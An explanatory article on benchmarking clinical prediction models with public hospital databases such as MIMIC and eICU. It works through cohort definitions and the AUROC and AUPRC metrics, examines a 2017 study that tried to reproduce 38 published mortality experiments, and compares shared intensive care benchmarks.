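# Benchmarking clinical prediction models on public electronic health records: the case for shared tasks and common cohorts

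## What is a clinical prediction benchmark made of?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses what a hospital knows about a patient to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death, a move to intensive care or a return visit. Hospitals used simple versions long before machine learning. Triage nurses sort arrivals by urgency, and early warning scores add up points for signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure. Hospitals now keep electronic health records (EHRs), which are digital records of patients' visits, measurements, tests, drugs and diagnoses, so researchers can fit models to hundreds of thousands of past cases with known outcomes.

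Two clinical prediction models are hard to rank if they were tested on different patients. Image recognition researchers had the same problem and adopted a shared test, a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (Bellamy, Beam and Celi, 2020) reports that the best program's first-guess accuracy on ImageNet rose from 50.9% to 88.5% over ten years. A benchmark for hospital data aims to make models comparable in the same way, by having everyone predict the same event for the same patients and score the results identically. This is harder with hospital records than with photographs because a record doesn't specify what to predict.

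### One patient, one prediction

In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her entries below follow the layout of a public database of emergency visits that *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:05 | Arrives by ambulance |
| 14:10 | Triage: heart rate 112, oxygen saturation 91%, systolic blood pressure 98, severity level 2 of 5 (1 is the most severe) |
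| 14:45 | A nurse lists the medicines she takes at home |
| 15:30 | Second set of vital signs |
| 15:50 | The drug cabinet dispenses an antibiotic |
| 19:20 | Leaves the department for a hospital ward |
| 23:40 | Moves to intensive care |
| Later | Coders assign a billing diagnosis, pneumonia |

Suppose researchers want to predict, at triage, who will need intensive care within 12 hours. They first need a cohort, the set of patients or visits in the study. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning*, excluded patients under 18 and visits without a triage level. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, also exclude patients who are already in the state the model should predict, where that can happen. In this example the unit is the visit, so a patient who returns can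 enter the cohort again.

The prediction time is when the model must make its prediction, here 14:10. The model may not use any later rows. Real data are not always as complete as this example. The triage table in MIMIC-IV-ED has no time column, so a researcher has to use the arrival time to place the triage measurements in the timeline.

The observation window is the part of the record before the prediction time that the model may use. It can be as short as the triage row or go back years; Xie and colleagues gave one of their models the diagnosis codes from the previous five years. The pneumonia code falls outside any window that ends at triage because coders assign it after she has left the department, even though the database stores it under the same visit number as her heart rate.

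The horizon is how far past the prediction time the researchers look for the event. A twelve-hour horizon starting at 14:10 ends at 02:10. The patient moved at 23:40, so her label, the recorded answer against which they score the model, is 1. With a six-hour horizon, the same record and inputs would have a label of 0.

If the prediction time is instead 19:20, when she leaves the department, the window includes the second set of vital signs and the antibiotic, the horizon runs to 07:20 the next morning, and the cohort excludes anyone who has already gone to intensive care. A paper could fairly describe either version as "predicting intensive care admission from emergency data".

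### Training, validation and test data

Researchers split the cohort into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model on the training set, adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A flexible enough model can nearly memorise its training cases, so its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on new patients. Researchers use the validation set to make choices that fitting does not settle, such as how many trees to use or when to stop training. They use the test set only for the final score.

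Training and test data have to be kept separate during preprocessing too. Many pipelines replace a missing blood pressure with a typical value, and Xie and colleagues used the median from the training set to fill gaps in both sets. They also set aside a fixed 20% of visits as a common test set and asked later researchers to use it "as infrequently as possible". Each time researchers check the test score, they may pick a model that happened to do well on those particular visits.

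### Two scores, worked by hand

Most papers in this field report two metrics, and both can be computed for a group of only six patients. In this example, a model has given each patient a predicted risk, and two of the six later had the outcome.

| Rank | Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | B | 0.70 | no |
| 3 | C | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | D | 0.40 | no |
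| 5 | E | 0.20 | no |
| 6 | F | 0.10 | no |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. Write $s$ for a patient's score and $y$ for the label, with $n_1$ patients who had the outcome and $n_0$ who did not:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

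The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so a tie counts as half a point. Here there are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. Patient A ranks above all four patients without the outcome, and C ranks above three of them but below B. The model therefore ranks 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, for a score of 0.875. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

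AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Imagine flagging patients from the top of the list downwards. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of all patients with the outcome whom the flags have reached. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ for precision and recall after $k$ flags, and $R_0 = 0$, the usual estimate is

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_{k}\,(R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

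Recall rises only when a flag lands on a patient with the outcome, at ranks 1 and 3. At rank 1 precision is 1/1, and at rank 3 it is 2/3. Each step adds half of the recall, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833. (This version goes by the name of average precision. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.792 for the same six patients, a gap as wide as many that papers report between methods.)

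The chance level of AUPRC is the share of patients with the outcome, here 2 in 6, or 0.333. If each of the four patients without the outcome were replaced by ten people with the same score, AUROC would stay at 0.875. AUPRC would fall to 0.583, because ten people with B's score would rank between A and C, and its chance level would fall to 0.048. An AUPRC therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how common the outcome is. In the cohort of Xie and colleagues, 47.3% of visits ended in a hospital admission and 3.5% led to a return within 72 hours. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be below the chance level for admission and more than eight times the chance level for a return visit.

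Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every risk in the table would change neither metric, so they don't measure whether 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

### The kinds of model

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Both work on a table with one row per prediction, so researchers must first summarize each record in columns such as the latest heart rate or the number of past admissions.

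A recurrent network is a neural network that processes the record one time step at a time and carries a running summary forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are the common types. For the woman above, a recurrent network could use the change between her two sets of vital signs without anyone defining a column for it.

Researchers train an EHR foundation model on many patient records without a specific task, then adapt it to particular predictions. Pollet and McDermott compare two such models. In the initial training, MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict the next entry in a record, while MOTOR learns to estimate the time until each of a panel of medical codes next occurs. To adapt a model, researchers either continue training all of it on the new task (fine-tuning) or freeze it and fit only a simple model on its output (linear probing).

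### The public databases

Seven databases recur in this literature. Three of them contain records from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) contains intensive care records, and MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) continues the series and adds people who came only to the emergency department. Both cover the years 2008 to 2012, so a model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV is tested at the same hospital and possibly on some of the same patients. MIMIC-IV-ED covers the emergency department and links to the same people's hospital and intensive care records. It was the only public emergency dataset until PhysioNet released *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)*.

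Two more American databases cover many hospitals. *eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) draws on a Philips system through which remote staff support intensive care units. Not every unit had every data connection, so a patient may have no laboratory results in eICU even though the hospital ran the tests. *Northwestern ICU (NWICU) database* (Moukheiber, Temps and colleagues, 2024) arranges records from a Chicago hospital network in the MIMIC-IV layout, which makes it easier to run the same code on NWICU and MIMIC-IV. The NWICU data come from the Covid-19 pandemic and include no deaths outside the network's hospitals.

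The European dataset HiRID contains bedside measurements from Bern taken every two minutes (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*). It gives each admission a new patient number, so users can't tell whether two stays belong to the same person. Amsterdam's university hospital released AmsterdamUMCdb, which *AmsterdamUMCdb v1.0.2* (Amsterdam UMC, 2020) describes as the first freely accessible intensive care database from the European Union. It has 23,106 admissions, according to *Sharing ICU Patient Data Responsibly* (Thoral and colleagues, 2021). A much larger edition has had a soft release, and the final release is due in 2026, according to *AmsterdamUMCdb* (Elbers, 2026).

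| Database | Place | Years | Size | Latest version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Boston, one hospital | 2001–2012 | over 40,000 intensive care patients | 1.4 (2016) | Johnson and colleagues, 2016 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, same hospital | 2008–2022 | 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions, 94,458 intensive care stays (counted in version 3.0) | 3.1 (2024) | Johnson and colleagues, 2024 |
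| MIMIC-IV-ED | Boston, same hospital | 2011–2019 | about 425,000 emergency stays | 2.2 (2023) | Johnson and colleagues, 2023 |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | over 200,000 unit stays, over 139,000 patients | 2.0 (2019) | Pollard and colleagues, 2019 |
| HiRID | Bern, one hospital | 2008–2016 | almost 34,000 admissions | 1.1.1 (2021) | Faltys and colleagues, 2021 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam | 2003–2023 | about 78,000 admissions, 65,000 patients | 2026.01 (soft release) | Elbers, 2026 |
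| NWICU | Chicago area, hospital network | discharges in 2020 and 2021 | over 25,000 patients | 0.1.0 (2024) | Moukheiber and colleagues, 2024 |

Public here means free to people who qualify. PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, hosts all the datasets except Amsterdam's. According to MIT's *Requesting access to the eICU Collaborative Research Database*, applicants complete an online course on research with human data, apply for a credentialed account and, if they are students or postdocs, name a supervisor as a reference. Approval may take several business days, though in 2026 PhysioNet warned applicants of a waitlist. Users also sign an agreement. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) explains that eICU users promise not to share the data, not to try to identify anyone, and to release the code behind any publication. HiRID's contributors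 also review each proposed study, and Amsterdam asks for the signature of a practising intensive care doctor.

Researchers download the hospital data with the outcomes included. In a typical machine learning competition, the organisers keep the test labels and score the entries. With hospital data, the same person usually cuts out the test set, trains the model and computes the score. Users of MIMIC typically define their own splits, according to *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). MIMIC's custodians removed 15,748 patients from MIMIC-IV in 2022 and 22,625 stays from the emergency module in 2023 to keep as an internal test set, but their release notes describe no way for outsiders to have a model scored on it.

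### Dataset, benchmark, baseline

In a review, Bellamy and colleagues define a benchmark as a public dataset with a well-defined split into training and test data, one or more clearly defined prediction tasks, and metrics chosen in advance. By this strict definition, MIMIC-IV is only a dataset, because it comes without a split, tasks or metrics. The emergency care set-up of Xie and colleagues qualifies because it has a fixed set of test visits, three defined outcomes, and AUROC and AUPRC as its main metrics.

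A baseline is a model that a new method ought to beat, such as a logistic regression or the nurse's triage level. Many papers call a baseline "a benchmark", and others use "we benchmarked" to mean "we compared". Bellamy and colleagues would use "baseline" and "compare" instead, partly because the loose usage made real benchmarks hard to find in a literature search.

A split into training and test sets is only well defined for one version of the data. Xie and colleagues began with 448,972 emergency visits. Ten weeks after their paper came out, the data's custodians withdrew 22,625 of these visits, so anyone who runs the published code on the current release gets a smaller cohort and cannot rebuild the same test set.

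## Why are results on the same hospital database hard to compare?

Two teams can use the same release of MIMIC to predict mortality and still test their models on different patients. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, measured how much such studies differ by trying to reproduce them from their published descriptions. All three had helped to create MIMIC-III, so they knew the data about as well as anyone. They did not contact the original authors because they wanted to learn what a reader could do with the paper alone.

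### Rebuilding 38 mortality experiments

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) searched papers from January 2015 to March 2017 that cited MIMIC-III or its predecessor MIMIC-II, whose patients are also in MIMIC-III. Of 328 studies that used the data, 27 had developed a mortality model, and they found nine more in reference lists. They dropped six that used bedside waveforms or did not report AUROC, and two with exclusion rules too complex to rebuild (one would have required reading chest X-ray reports). The remaining 28 studies included 38 experiments, because some had tried several outcomes, patient groups or observation windows.

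Johnson and colleagues started every rebuilt cohort with the same four exclusions: patients under 15; stays with no charted observations, no heart rate or an incomplete admission record; organ donor accounts, which the hospital often records as readmissions; and stays under four hours. They then applied whatever rules the original paper stated.

For each vital sign, they took the first, last, lowest and highest value in the window. For each laboratory test, they took the first and last value, looking back a further 24 hours because staff order these tests less often. They added urine output and a consciousness score, and left out treatments. They fitted a logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees to these inputs, without tuning either. They scored the models with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the patients into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four.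 They kept all of a patient's stays in the same group, so no patient was in the training and test sets at the same time.

Johnson and colleagues report that in half of the experiments the rebuilt sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, though a strict count from their tables gives 17 of 38. That probably understates the problem, because seven of the cohorts were bound to match. Four used a ready-made set of 4,000 stays from a 2012 PhysioNet competition, and three were random subsamples of a stated size. Of the other 31 experiments, 17 were off by a quarter or more. The largest gap in patient numbers was for a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues, which reported 10,202 patients, while the rebuilt cohort had 21,969.

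Cohorts of similar size can also contain different patients. Johnson and colleagues count a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits among their most faithful reconstructions, because a PhD thesis fully describes its cohort. The original and reconstructed cohorts are close in size, but 17.0% of patients died in one and 6.35% in the other. The table lists this case with the Ghassemi study, a 2016 study by Grnarova and colleagues that used clinical notes, and a study by Che and colleagues on the competition data.

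| Published study | Outcome | Sample, reported / rebuilt | Died, reported / rebuilt | AUROC, reported / rebuilt with gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassemi, 2015 | death in hospital | 10,202 / 21,969 | not given / 13.51% | 0.812 / 0.878 |
| Hug and Szolovits, 2009 | death within 30 days of leaving intensive care | 10,066 / 10,696 | 17.0% / 6.35% | 0.879 / 0.855 |
| Grnarova, 2016 | death within 30 days of leaving hospital | 31,244 / 29,572 | 3.70% / 16.36% | 0.858 / 0.959 |
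| Che, 2016 | death in hospital (2012 competition data) | 4,000 / 4,000 | 13.85% / 14.35% | 0.842 / 0.846 |

Many of the papers left out patient selection rules that a reader needs, such as the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, and whether a second stay in intensive care counts. Others stated a rule too loosely to apply. Johnson and colleagues found "at least 1 heart rate observation" easy to implement, but "excluded patients missing data" was too vague to be much use. "Medical intensive care patients" is ambiguous in a way only an insider would notice. It can mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of the medical team, and the two groups don't fully overlap. Only 3 of the 28 papers had open code that would have settled such questions.

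Some studies may have left out patient selection rules that seemed too obvious to state. Johnson and colleagues suspect that several studies of death after discharge excluded patients who died in hospital but did not report it. Their own version kept these patients, which may explain why the published death rate in the Grnarova row is less than a quarter of the rebuilt one.

### Did gradient boosting win?

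In the 22 experiments that predicted death in hospital, gradient boosting on the rebuilt cohort scored above the published model in 18. It did so in 14 of the 16 experiments with other outcomes. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the study, beat the published result in 14 of the 22 and 13 of the 16. (The paper itself gives 82% for gradient boosting and 64% for logistic regression, which fit a count by study: 23 and 18 of 28.)

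The two scores in each row come from different patients, so they don't show that most of the published models were worse than an untuned standard method. The Grnarova study, for example, used the whole hospital stay as its observation window. If the rebuilt cohort includes people who died in hospital, the window contains their last hours, which makes them easy for a model to identify. Much of the increase from 0.858 to 0.959 could come from these patients.

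The test data differ as well. Johnson and colleagues averaged results over five folds of their own and could not reuse the original studies' test patients. Some of those studies used MIMIC-II, which took admission and discharge times from a different hospital system than MIMIC-III, so the same length-of-stay rule can select slightly different patients in the two databases. Many of the original studies also used mortality only as a quick check that a method for summarizing patients worked, and were not designed to predict death as well as possible.

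Later researchers sometimes cite the study for more than it shows. Pollet and McDermott, for example, say it found that the reported gains of neural networks over gradient-boosted trees often reversed on reproduction. But its tables sort the published models only into linear and non-linear, and several of the models that gradient boosting beat were linear. I would not use the study to rank methods, but it is much stronger evidence that the published scores could not be used to rank them.

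### One row in detail

In March 2017, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues proposed four shared prediction tasks on MIMIC-III in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* and released the code that builds them. Their cohort for predicting death in hospital had 42,276 stays and 4,493 deaths (10.63%). Their best AUROC was 0.8625, from a recurrent network trained on all four tasks at once. When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the cohort, it had 45,493 stays, 10.54% of which ended in death. On this version, gradient boosting reached an AUROC of 0.9406 and logistic regression 0.9286.

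This looks like one of the better reconstructions, because the cohort sizes differ by under 8% and the death rates are almost the same. But the two models were probably predicting different things, so the gap of 0.078 may not mean that the network is much worse.

The network predicts mortality at hour 48 of the stay, which makes sense only for patients who are still in intensive care at that point. The March paper does not state a minimum stay, but later papers that use the task do. *Using Clinical Notes with Time Series Data for ICU Management* (2019), for example, describes the mortality task as limited to patients with at least 48 hours in intensive care. *Attend and Diagnose* (2017), which appeared eight months after the March paper, lists 14,659 training, 3,244 validation and 3,236 test stays for the task. These add up to 21,139, half of the 42,276 in the March paper, and 13% of the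 patients died. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) also gives 21,139. Very likely, then, the 0.8625 came from the smaller group and 42,276 is the size of the larger cohort from which all four tasks draw.

The rebuilt cohort had no 48-hour rule, which makes the task easier because the rule removes some patients whose outcomes are easy to predict. If a patient dies 20 hours after admission, her last blood pressure and lowest consciousness score in the window come from her final hours, so the model has little left to predict. A patient who moves to an ordinary ward after a day with normal readings is also easy to predict. Going by the death rates, the rule removes roughly 1,700 of the 4,493 deaths.

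Two other results fit this explanation. Johnson and colleagues rebuilt one study with windows of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and their gradient boosting score rose from 0.906 to 0.923 to 0.931, as expected if longer windows take in more final hours. The published scores fell from 0.866 to 0.799 to 0.739, so that study's task was probably different again. In 2024, Lindenmeyer and colleagues reached only 0.868 on the 21,139 stays with a transformer, a newer type of neural network. It would be surprising for a newer model to score so far below the 0.94 reported for gradient boosting in 2017 if both had been tested on the same task.

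Harutyunyan and colleagues slightly misdescribe the test set in their March paper. They call it 5,070 stays, or 15%, but 5,070 is 15% of their 33,798 patients and only 12% of their stays.

### The argument for shared tasks

Johnson and colleagues ended by calling for open code and common benchmark datasets. The case for these can be laid out in four premises:

1. A score describes a model together with its patients, outcome, window and inputs, so two scores compare two models only if everything else is the same.
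2. A written description is not enough to keep everything else the same.
3. A public dataset, with code that builds the cohort and the split, comes close to doing so.
4. Researchers will use the same data and code only if a common task gives them a reason to.

If all four hold, a field that wants to know which methods work should agree on some shared tasks.

Few people would dispute the premise about what a score describes. The premise about written descriptions rests mainly on the 38 experiments, but the problem extends beyond machine learning. *Machine learning-enabled systematic review on coded healthcare data in heart failure research* examined 40 heart failure studies that used coded records, and only 19 clearly described how the researchers had built and linked the dataset.

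The best evidence in the 2017 study for the claim that shared data and code fix the problem comes from the competition data. Four of the experiments used the same 4,000 stays, and their published scores range from 0.818 to 0.860. An untuned gradient boosting model scored 0.846 on those stays, within 0.03 of every published score, while the gaps in other experiments reach 0.19. It beat three of the four published models, two of them by less than 0.005. The match still isn't perfect, since the reported and rebuilt death rates differ by half a percentage point, or about 20 patients.

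The motivation for shared tasks comes mostly from outside medicine. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) argues that machine learning has advanced quickly because three practices matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can re-run exactly, and competing on challenges. Each challenge has a public dataset, a fixed metric, enrolled competitors and a public leaderboard. Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility" because a researcher can run another team's experiment within minutes and start changing it.

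He also sets out what goes wrong when one of the three is missing. With data and code but no challenge, researchers have no defined task in common. With data and a challenge but no code, nobody can build on the winner's method, as in the Netflix competition to predict film ratings. With code and a challenge but no data, researchers have no common dataset. He places clinical research on human subjects in this last group.

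MIMIC largely meets the need for shared data, though not by Donoho's strict standard, which requires immediate access without permission. But in 2017, most mortality studies using it had no open code, and the outcomes they predicted ranged from death in hospital to death within two years of discharge. Their results therefore could not be compared, even though they came from the same database.

Donoho's larger claim, that these habits explain the speed of progress in AI, is harder to assess. He supports it with history and his own long experience, but he notes that the same decade brought thousands of hires and billions of dollars of computing. It is hard to separate their effects from those of the habits. The case for shared clinical tasks doesn't depend on this claim, because comparable scores would be worth having even if they didn't speed up progress.

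### Does a fixed task narrow research?

A shared task may also direct researchers' effort badly. Raising the score on the 48-hour mortality task does nothing for patients who die or are transferred out of intensive care within two days. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose their four tasks partly because MIMIC-III had the data and partly to cover several types of machine learning problem. In their diagnosis task, a model must identify a patient's conditions from the record of the entire stay, because the diagnosis codes carry no times, but few doctors need that answer at the bedside. Donoho concedes that some competitions are so close that a set of random tweaks can win.

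Shared code makes it easy to change a benchmark and to show readers what changed. A researcher interested in early deaths can change the minimum stay and publish the change, so readers know exactly what differs. *Using Clinical Notes*, for example, kept the benchmark's test set but dropped patients who had no notes, and warned that its scores were no longer directly comparable with the originals. Most of the 28 papers gave no such warning.

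Pollet and McDermott suggest that the choice of task may matter less than people think. They trained 12 models on MIMIC-IV and NWICU, using ten clinical tasks written by experts and ten random tasks for each database. A random task asks whether a randomly chosen code will appear in the record within a randomly chosen time. They ranked the models by average AUROC on each of the four sets of tasks, then checked how often two sets agreed on which of two models was better. Agreement ranged from 76% to 92%, compared with 50% expected by chance. If random tasks can be used to rank models nearly as well as expert-written ones, choosing a slightly wrong shared task does limited harm.

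This holds for averages over ten tasks, but the objection is about relying on one. On single clinical tasks, 15.2% of the pairwise comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 16.7% on NWICU went against the average, so someone who relied on one clinical task would get roughly one comparison in six the wrong way round. I therefore read their results as support for using a varied set of shared tasks rather than a single one. They also used only two databases, both American, and they say that clinical tasks remain essential for judging whether a model is fit for use.

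### Reproducibility in 2025 and 2026

The problems of 2017 persist. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research on the database, lists cohort definitions, data cleaning and unclear documentation as obstacles to replication, even though the MIMIC Code Repository provides public scripts for extracting and preparing the data.

The broadest count comes from *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026), which covers 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health and 2,082 from the PubMed database, all from 2018 to 2024. Of these papers, 74% either used private data or did not share code. About 60–70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers, and fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked to code. At the conference where Johnson and colleagues had presented their study, at least 58%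 of recent papers still had no code link in the main text. Papers on electronic health records shared code less often than papers on any other topic studied.

These figures come from a keyword search, which Wu and colleagues checked by hand on 30 papers. Both methods found code in 23% of the papers, but the search found public data in only 33%, compared with 50% by hand. Correcting for the missed data would probably change the 74% only a little, since a paper without code fails the test whatever data it used. A link to code is also weak proof, because the code may be incomplete or may not run. Public code is much rarer in medicine as a whole. Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, estimate that fewer than 0.5% of articles since 2016 have it.

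There is little agreement on what a code release should contain. Under TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should state whether their analysis code is available. In February 2026, Pollard, Sounack and colleagues described their plans for a more specific checklist in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*. It will cover topics such as software dependencies, licences and testing. They plan to survey at least 200 people and keep the items on which at least 70% agree.

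The technical obstacles to rebuilding a cohort exactly now look smaller, and success depends mostly on whether its authors released the code. *EHR2Trace* (2026) describes a program that converts hospital records into standard formats. The program built a synthetic dataset four times, with changes to the number of parallel workers, the input order and the reuse of stored results, and produced the same 60 byte-identical files each time. The steps timed for MIMIC-IV add up to about eight hours on one machine.

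Rebuilding other people's work also takes much less work now that AI agents can do a lot of it. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce findings from 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry and then vary the analysis. The agents flagged an analytical choice that might change the result in 9.5% of the findings they fully reproduced. Pollet and McDermott used coding agents to re-implement all 12 of their models, including the gradient boosting model from the 2017 study. They assigned one agent to each model and used the same template and tests for all of them, including a run on shuffled labels, where a working model should predict no better than chance. Pollet and McDermott did not consult the original authors, and they caution that their versions may contain errors.

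## What do the shared benchmarks for intensive care and hospital stays fix?

Shared benchmarks for hospital data take three forms, which differ in how much they fix in advance. The most complete benchmarks consist of finished tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues published a set for MIMIC-III in 2017, and *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (Purushotham, Meng and colleagues, 2017) provided a second set on the same database. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2019) then adapted the 2017 tasks to eICU, which covers 208 hospitals. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) offers tasks on Stanford records for models already trained on other patients.

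Other groups publish code that turns a raw database into tables a model can use, and leave some choices to the user. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) does this for MIMIC-III, and *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water and colleagues, 2023) does it for several intensive care databases. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) shares only task definitions, written so that a program can run them on any hospital's records.

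In the table, "user" means that each researcher decides.

| Design | Data | Cohort | Split | Inputs | Metric | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 42,276 stays, then rules for each task | fixed test set of 5,070 patients | 17 variables | set for each task | yes |
| Purushotham and colleagues | MIMIC-III and a subset of it | first admissions of 35,627 adults | five-fold cross-validation | three sets, of 17, 20 and 135 | AUROC and AUPRC; squared error for length of stay | yes |
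| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | eICU | 73,718 patients, then rules for each task | five-fold cross-validation | 20 variables | six for classification, two for length of stay | yes |
| MIMIC-Extract | MIMIC-III | default of 34,472 patients, adjustable | user | 104 grouped variables or 269 raw ones | user, with worked examples | yes |
| Yet Another ICU Benchmark | several intensive care databases | shared code, adjustable | shared training code | variables matched across databases | shared evaluation code | yes |
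| EHRSHOT | 6,739 Stanford patients | 15 tasks | released with the data | user | AUROC and AUPRC at several training set sizes | yes |
| ACES | any dataset in a suitable format | task file | user | user, within the task's window | user | yes |

### Fixed sets of tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues keep only adults and drop every hospital admission with more than one intensive care stay or a transfer between units. MIMIC-III attaches diagnosis codes to the hospital admission, so having one stay per admission makes it clear which stay a label belongs to. Their code keeps only 17 variables from each stay, such as the capillary refill rate and the parts of a standard consciousness score. This reduces the cohort's data from over 250 million events (single measurements, observations or treatments) to about 31 million.

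| Task | What the model predicts | When | Training / test cases | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | death before leaving hospital | once, at hour 48 | 17,903 / 3,236 stays | AUROC, AUPRC |
| Decompensation | death within the next 24 hours | every hour from hour 4 | 2,908,414 / 523,208 hours | AUROC, AUPRC |
| Length of stay | time left in intensive care, in ten ranges | every hour from hour 4 | 2,925,434 / 525,912 hours | weighted kappa, mean absolute difference |
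| Phenotyping | which of 25 conditions the patient has | once, after the stay | 35,621 / 6,281 stays | average AUROC over the 25 |

(Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a guess more the further it falls from the true range.)

The two hourly tasks give longer stays more weight. A patient who stays 20 days adds roughly 480 predictions to the decompensation score, while one who leaves after a day adds about 20. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose this weighting because they wanted to measure accuracy per prediction, but a hospital that cares about each patient equally might prefer a different average.

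Later papers gain most from the fixed test set. It contains 15% of the patients, with all of their stays, and all four tasks use it, so new models are tested on the same patients as old ones. It is still small for comparing models on mortality. Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the test set 10,000 times with replacement and counted how often one model beat another. On the other three tasks, their LSTM networks beat the linear models in at least 95% of the samples. On mortality, three of the six networks fell short of that threshold. Two papers that use the same split can therefore report a difference in mortality prediction that would disappear on a different set of 3,236 stays.

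A later version of the paper confirms the 48-hour minimum stay for the mortality task, but the paper and the code differ in places. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that they apply no further filter for phenotyping, although the two sets in that row add up to 41,902 stays, 374 fewer than the full cohort. They also write that they remove extreme outliers, but in 2019 Wang and colleagues found a note in the repository that outlier detection was switched off. Researchers who want comparable scores therefore need to treat the code as the definition of the benchmark and the paper as a good but imperfect summary of it.

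Purushotham and colleagues instead tested whether neural networks still need experts to clean the data. They built three sets of inputs. Set A has the 17 variables of SAPS II, a points score for severity of illness, with outliers removed and related measurements merged. Set B has the same information in 20 variables, unmerged and almost uncleaned. Set C has 135 raw variables, which they picked from over 20,000 because few values were missing. They report that the networks did best on raw inputs.

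The design suits that experiment but makes a poor shared benchmark. It defines mortality in five ways: death in hospital, death within two or three days of entering intensive care, and death within 30 days or a year of discharge. It also uses two observation windows, 24 and 48 hours, and the two-day outcome makes sense only with the shorter one. That leaves nine combinations of outcome and window, or 27 with the three input sets. Purushotham and colleagues also extracted a subset of the data, from the hospital's older software, which doubles the number. Readers learn very little from a result reported as "mortality on the Purushotham benchmark" unless the paper also states which of these settings it used.

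They also used five-fold cross-validation instead of a fixed test set. This uses the data well and gives a steadier average than a single small test set, but later researchers have to recreate the same five groups, and no patients are left for a final check.

Some of the labels are hard to rebuild from the text. The cohort table describes the final 35,627 admissions as those where the "adult patient died 24 hours after the first admission", but 31,889 of these patients left hospital alive. The rule was presumably a stay of at least 24 hours. For the newer half of the data, the outcomes table gives a two-day death rate of 1.5% and a three-day rate of 1.4%. The three-day rate could not be lower if both rates counted deaths from admission among the same patients.

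### The same tasks on many hospitals

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues copied the four tasks of Harutyunyan and colleagues so that readers could compare results on eICU with those on MIMIC-III. Their mortality task also requires 48 hours in intensive care, which leaves 30,680 of the 73,718 patients. Their best model, an LSTM that reads the record forwards and backwards, reached an AUROC of 0.866 from the first 48 hours and 0.837 from the first 24. Logistic regression reached 0.823 and 0.800.

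The eICU and MIMIC-III tasks have the same names but differ in some details. For decompensation, the eICU version has the model read the previous 12 hours and predict every six hours, while the MIMIC-III version uses the whole stay so far and predicts every hour. For length of stay, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues replaced kappa with R², the share of the variation that the model explains, and their best model explained 7.5%. Readers cannot convert that figure into a kappa, so they cannot directly compare the length-of-stay results on the two databases.

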